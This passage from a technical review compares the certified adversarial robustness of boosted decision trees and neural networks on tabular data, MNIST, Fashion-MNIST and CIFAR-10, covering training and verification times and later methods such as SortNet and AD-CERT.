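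In the German credit data, 70% of the applicants are good risks, so a constant model is 70% accurate, and no method in the table beats it by more than two points under attack. On ionosphere, GROOT reaches 92%, compared with 64% for the constant model. The three largest datasets are harder to judge because the researchers changed the class proportions when they drew their samples. On all three, the boosted stumps have the same accuracy with and without an attack, which could mean that they are very robust or that they mostly predict one class. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some ordinary boosted trees mostly predict one class on the fraud data, which they had hoped to prevent by also tuning for accuracy.

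The methods differ far more in training time than in robustness:

| Method | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| GROOT forests and forests with Chen and colleagues' rule | 0.15 to 4 s | 10 to 100 times the training time |
| Provably boosted stumps | 11 to 2,823 s | About a tenth of the training time |
| Treant forests | 539 to 2,905 s, on the three smallest datasets only | Down to a thousandth of the training time |

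On payment fraud, the boosted stumps were two points more robust than the GROOT forest but took 47 minutes to train, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forest. Gerlach and colleagues therefore rate the two kinds of forest in the first row as the most efficient to train. Ordinary boosted trees and those with Chen and colleagues' rule were the fastest to verify but were also among the less robust models.

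Training time did not predict verification time overall, but among the methods that did well, those that trained faster took longer to verify. Verification time matters more than it appears from these single runs, because tuning for robustness requires verifying every candidate model. To reduce computation, the researchers checked only a small sample of inputs during tuning.

Gerlach and colleagues verified every model, including the boosted stumps, with the MILP solver SCIP. If they had used the much faster exact algorithm for stumps, verification would have added almost nothing to the boosted stumps' total runtime, though training would still have been slow.

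### Neural networks on tabular data

Andriushchenko and Hein consider their method mainly suitable for tabular data, but they compared it with neural networks only on images, because research on robust networks had no established tabular benchmarks. More recent tabular comparisons rely on attacks.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares a fully connected neural network with two kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training points. The attack, CaFA, is designed to follow rules that link the features of a record. The kernel machines were more robust on the phishing-website and bank-marketing datasets, and the network was clearly more robust on the census data. The comparison includes no tree ensembles. It also leaves out every attacked record that breaks a rule, so the accuracies for different models may cover different records. A certificate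 for the whole ℓ∞ ball avoids this problem because it covers all records in the ball, whether or not they obey the rules.

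## Certified accuracy on images, and the comparison with neural networks

Images are awkward for decision trees because each split compares a single pixel with a threshold. Andriushchenko and Hein used images mainly because other researchers had already certified neural networks on the same test sets at the same ε. They trained boosted trees on three ten-class benchmarks: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

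### The results from 2019

The trees for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST could be up to 30 levels deep, and those for CIFAR-10 up to four. Andriushchenko and Hein also trained on copies of the images shifted by one pixel horizontally and vertically.

Andriushchenko and Hein compared the trees with convolutional networks from 2018 and 2019, most of them by other groups. Wong and Kolter, and later Wong and colleagues, had trained networks on a bound from linear relaxations. Xiao and colleagues had trained networks to be easier to verify, and Gowal and colleagues had used interval arithmetic (explained below). One network came from Dvijotham and colleagues, and another from a paper by Croce and colleagues that Andriushchenko and Hein co-authored.

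| Dataset | ε | Model | Ordinary test error | Robust error, at least | Robust error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Wong and colleagues | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Xiao and colleagues | 2.67% | 7.95% | 19.32% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Boosted trees | 2.68% | 12.46% | 12.46% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Gowal and colleagues | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
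| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Croce and colleagues | 14.50% | 26.60% | 30.70% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Boosted trees | 14.15% | 23.17% | 23.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Xiao and colleagues | 59.55% | 73.22% | 79.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wong and colleagues | 71.33% | not given | 78.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Boosted trees | 58.46% | 74.69% | 74.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Dvijotham and colleagues | 59.38% | 67.68% | 70.79% |
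| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

For the networks, the lower figure comes from an attack and the upper one from a proof, so the true robust error lies between them. The trees are more robust than the MNIST network of Wong and colleagues and both Fashion-MNIST networks, because the trees' robust error is below the lower figure for each of those models. Both networks of Gowal and colleagues are more robust than the trees. The MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues might be more or less robust than the trees, because its true robust error could be anywhere between 7.95% and 19.32%.

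A model that always predicts the same class has an error of about 89% on MNIST and 90% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The trees' error under attack is 86% lower than this on MNIST and 74% lower on Fashion-MNIST, but only 17% lower on CIFAR-10.

### Exact values and the tree-wise bound

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST errors for the trees are exact values from a MILP solver. Andriushchenko and Hein simplified the solver's task by asking only whether some change within ε flips the prediction, without looking for the smallest such change. This made it about 100 times faster on average, but the two runs still took days:

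| Dataset | Exact robust error | Solver time | Tree-wise bound | Time for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.5% | 5.5 days | 15.8% | 4.6 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23.2% | 3.3 days | 25.9% | 4.2 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.7% | not stated | not stated | not stated |

(The paper gives the speed-up on MNIST as 135,893 times, but the times it reports give only about 103,000.)

On MNIST, the bound gives a certified accuracy of 84.2%, compared with the exact 87.5%, which takes days of solver time to compute. About 330 of the 10,000 test images are therefore robust but not certified by the bound. Using the bound would not change how the trees rank against the networks on either dataset.

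The gap of about three percentage points is much larger than in the two-class experiments, where the bound for depth-four trees was at most 0.5 points too high. This is probably because the ten-class bound has to combine trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained separately for two classes.

The CIFAR-10 figure is less well documented. The paper gives 74.69% as both the lower and upper values for the error, so the figure is exact as reported, but the appendix has no solver time or separate tree-wise bound for this dataset. The two values could also match because an attack succeeded on every image that the bound failed to certify. If 74.69% were only the tree-wise bound, the true error could be lower but not higher, so a certified accuracy of 25.3% is safe to quote either way.

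The training method made a large difference on these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' boosted trees had about the same ordinary errors as Andriushchenko and Hein's, but their exact robust errors were 31.2% on MNIST and 65.1% on Fashion-MNIST. However, Chen and colleagues' trees were only eight levels deep, and Andriushchenko and Hein acknowledge that greater depth might have helped.

### Why thresholds work on handwritten digits

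Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, and the robust model for the digits 2 and 6 has almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, out of reach from either value at ε = 0.3. In general, an attacker can't move such a pixel across a threshold b with

ε < b ≤ 1 − ε

If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, a model whose thresholds all lie in this range would have the same error with and without an attack, whatever the shape of its trees.

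Somewhat less than a fifth of the pixels are grey, mostly at the edges of strokes. An attacker can use these pixels because a grey value of 0.4, for example, can move to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7 and so cross a threshold at 0.5. The error on the ten digits can therefore rise from 2.7% to 12.5%, even though most pixels are useless to the attacker.

The range of safe thresholds shrinks as ε grows and disappears at 0.5. No other kind of model could do better at ε = 0.5, because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

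Ordinary training doesn't favor thresholds in the middle of the range, because a threshold at 0.01 separates background from ink about as well as one at 0.5. In several of Andriushchenko and Hein's examples, a change of 0.004, or one grey level, is enough to make ordinary trees confuse a 1 with a 5.

For the robust stumps, the smallest change that flips a prediction is usually just above 0.3. This suggests that many of their thresholds are just too far away for the attacker they were trained against to cross. Their robust error could therefore rise steeply at a slightly larger ε, so a good result at 0.3 is weak evidence of robustness at 0.35.

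### Why this does not carry over to photographs

Pixel values in photographs are not concentrated at 0 and 1. If a pixel's colour value were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across images, then for any threshold away from the ends, about 6% of images would have a value within 8/255 of it.

That alone does not explain the poor result on CIFAR-10. If the grey values on MNIST are spread evenly, the same kind of estimate puts up to 12% of its pixels within 0.3 of a threshold at 0.5, so individual thresholds are not obviously easier to cross on CIFAR-10. The clustering of pixel values on MNIST lets a model tolerate an ε almost ten times as large as on CIFAR-10.

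The bigger difference is in the error without an attack. The CIFAR-10 trees misclassify 58.5% of the unmodified test images, and the attack adds 16.2 percentage points. Robust training may cause part of the error on unmodified images, since certified networks also have high error on them. But a single pixel also carries much less information in a photograph than in an MNIST image. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so ink at a given position is good evidence for some digits and against others. The colour of one pixel in a photograph depends on the lighting, the background and the position of the animal or vehicle.

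Deeper trees can combine several pixels. The exact robust errors of the provably trained models on the two-class tasks show how much this helps:

| Task | Stumps | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 5 | 3.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 9.2% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 10.8% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Traffic signs, 100 and roadworks | 6.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 10.6% |
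| Traffic signs, 30 and 70 | 27.6% | 23.4% | 20.9% | 21.1% |

The error falls with every increase in depth on the digits, but on the traffic signs the deepest trees are no better than those of depth four, and on one pair they are much worse. Overfitting may be part of the reason, since the traffic-sign tasks have only 4,200 and 2,940 training images, compared with about 12,000 for each of the other tasks.

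### Certified robustness without visual competence

Andriushchenko and Hein counted how often each pixel appears in the splits of the certified traffic-sign models and found that the models rely mainly on a few pixels. On the signs for a speed limit of 100 and for roadworks, trees can get an error below 1% while ignoring almost the whole image.

Andriushchenko and Hein warn that shifting these images by several pixels would completely ruin the models' performance. They do not report a test of this, but it would be expected of a model that checks for a certain colour at a fixed position.

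A certificate at ε = 8/255 does not cover a one-pixel sideways shift of the image, because the shift can put a white pixel where a black one was. That is a change of nearly 1, or about 30 times the certified radius. The certificate does cover faint noise on all 3,072 colour values at once. An ε large enough to include the shift would also let an attacker replace the image with any other, so no useful model could be certified at that radius.

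Certificates for neural networks at 8/255 do not cover shifts, for the same reason. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it is usually less sensitive to where an object is, but its certified accuracy does not measure this advantage.

The second pair of signs, for speed limits of 30 and 70, is harder to tell apart because the signs have the same shape and colours and differ only in one digit. The robust error is much higher for this pair at every depth.

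### How certified networks have improved

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method of Gowal and colleagues, starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. The result always contains the true range of outputs but can be much too wide. For example, if x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and one neuron outputs x and another −x, their sum is always 0. IBP gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 because it computes the sum as if the two neurons could vary independently. The tree-wise bound loses precision in the same way, but only once, when it adds up the trees, whereas IBP can lose precision at every layer.

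Training a network on its IBP bound makes the bound tighter, but it also restricts what the network can compute. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe how newer methods mix this bound with adversarial training. In their own method, AD-CERT, an adversarially trained network acts as a teacher for a second network, which minimises

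(1 − α) · D + α · L_IBP

D measures how much the second network's output on an attacked image differs from the teacher's output on the clean image. L_IBP is the loss computed from the IBP bound, and α sets the balance between the two. The total is no longer necessarily an upper bound on the robust loss, so all guarantees come from a verifier run after training.

Andriushchenko and Hein recommend the opposite for trees, advising against adversarial training because a tight upper bound is available. Tight bounds also exist for networks, but training on them has consistently worked worse than training on the loose IBP bound. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation, that tighter bounds make the training objective discontinuous and harder to minimise.

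Another line of work builds the guarantee into the network. In the ℓ∞-distance networks of *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021), each neuron stores a list of weights w and outputs

max over k of |x_k − w_k| + b

If no input to an ℓ∞-distance neuron changes by more than ε, its output can't change by more than ε either. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) notes that this property passes from layer to layer, so it holds for the whole network. If no pixel changes by more than ε, then no class score does, and the prediction can't change if the highest score leads the next one by more than 2ε. Checking this takes a single run of the network.

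SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), has the same property and higher certified accuracy. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) raised that accuracy further by adding up to ten million artificial images to the training data. Their image generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

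The table gives certified accuracies at the ε used in 2019. The CC-DIST figure is the one Melis and colleagues list for an earlier teacher-based method.

| Model | Published | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 2018 | 91.95% | 32.04% |
| Boosted trees | 2019 | 87.54% | 25.31% |
| ℓ∞-distance network | February 2021 | 93.09% | 35.42% |
| SortNet | October 2022 | 93.40% | 40.39% |
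| SortNet with generated images | May 2023 | not tested | 41.78% |
| CC-DIST | February 2026 | not listed | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | June 2026 | 93.98% | 35.84% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it is well behind SortNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of SortNet's kind the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this radius. Networks certified against ℓ2 changes have higher reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, one such network, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), has only 21.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, which is below the trees' certified accuracy.

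No ten-class result for trees at these radii seems to have replaced the 2019 figures. Guo and colleagues report that their method performs comparably to or better than earlier provably robust tree methods, but their image results in the section on robust splits cover only two-class tasks. The experiments with large-spread ensembles also used only two classes, and smaller radii.

### Two explanations for the close results of 2019

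Andriushchenko and Hein took their results as a strong sign that certified networks were over-regularised, particularly at large ε. On this view, training for provable robustness had restricted the networks so much that they did no better than trees that split on individual pixels.

If this was right, less restrictive training should have helped, and it did at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy rises from 55.99% for IBP to 65.08% for AD-CERT in the figures Melis and colleagues list, and ordinary accuracy rises from 67.49% to 79.21%. At 8/255, certified accuracy rises by only about half a point, from 35.28% to 35.84%. The 35.28% is from a later benchmark of IBP and is 3.2 points higher than Gowal and colleagues' original result, so most of the progress with this family of networks came from better use of IBP, which already existed in 2018.

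At the larger radius, networks trained to be certifiable still lose a lot of ordinary accuracy, as Andriushchenko and Hein suspected. AD-CERT's teacher classifies 73.55% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the network trained from it classifies 53.69%. Under a strong standard set of attacks, the gap narrows to 41.99% versus 36.69%. But the teacher is nearly impossible to certify. The verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. Certifiable networks no longer perform like pixel-threshold trees, though, and the best of them is 16.5 points ahead on CIFAR-10.

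The other explanation is that the trees looked good because MNIST suits them, and that they lack the features needed for harder images. Andriushchenko and Hein partly agree, writing that trees splitting on pixel values are not the most suitable models for computer vision because they don't allow for shifts or changes of viewpoint. The later results fit this explanation better. Since 2019, the gap between the trees and the best network has grown from 6.7 to 16.5 points on CIFAR-10, and from 4.4 to 6.4 points on MNIST, where Melis and colleagues consider performance saturated.

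According to Altstidl and colleagues, SortNet holds the record on CIFAR-10 even though it consists largely of fully connected layers, which lack the built-in tolerance for shifts that convolutional networks have. Handling shifts therefore can't fully explain why neural networks do better than trees. SortNet's advantage more likely comes from neurons that combine information from many pixels before the network makes a decision.

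Some of the growing gap may also reflect the greater effort put into training networks. Altstidl and colleagues' best network trained for 6,000 passes over the data, with generated images making up 70% of each pass. These images raised its certified accuracy from 36.50% to 41.78%. Generated images might help trees too, but the 2019 algorithm's training time grows quadratically with the number of images, so using millions of them would be impractical.

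Certified networks also have low certified accuracy on harder image datasets. Training with generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 9.20% to 17.28% at ε = 8/255. AD-CERT reaches 28.19% on TinyImageNet, but at an ε of only 1/255.
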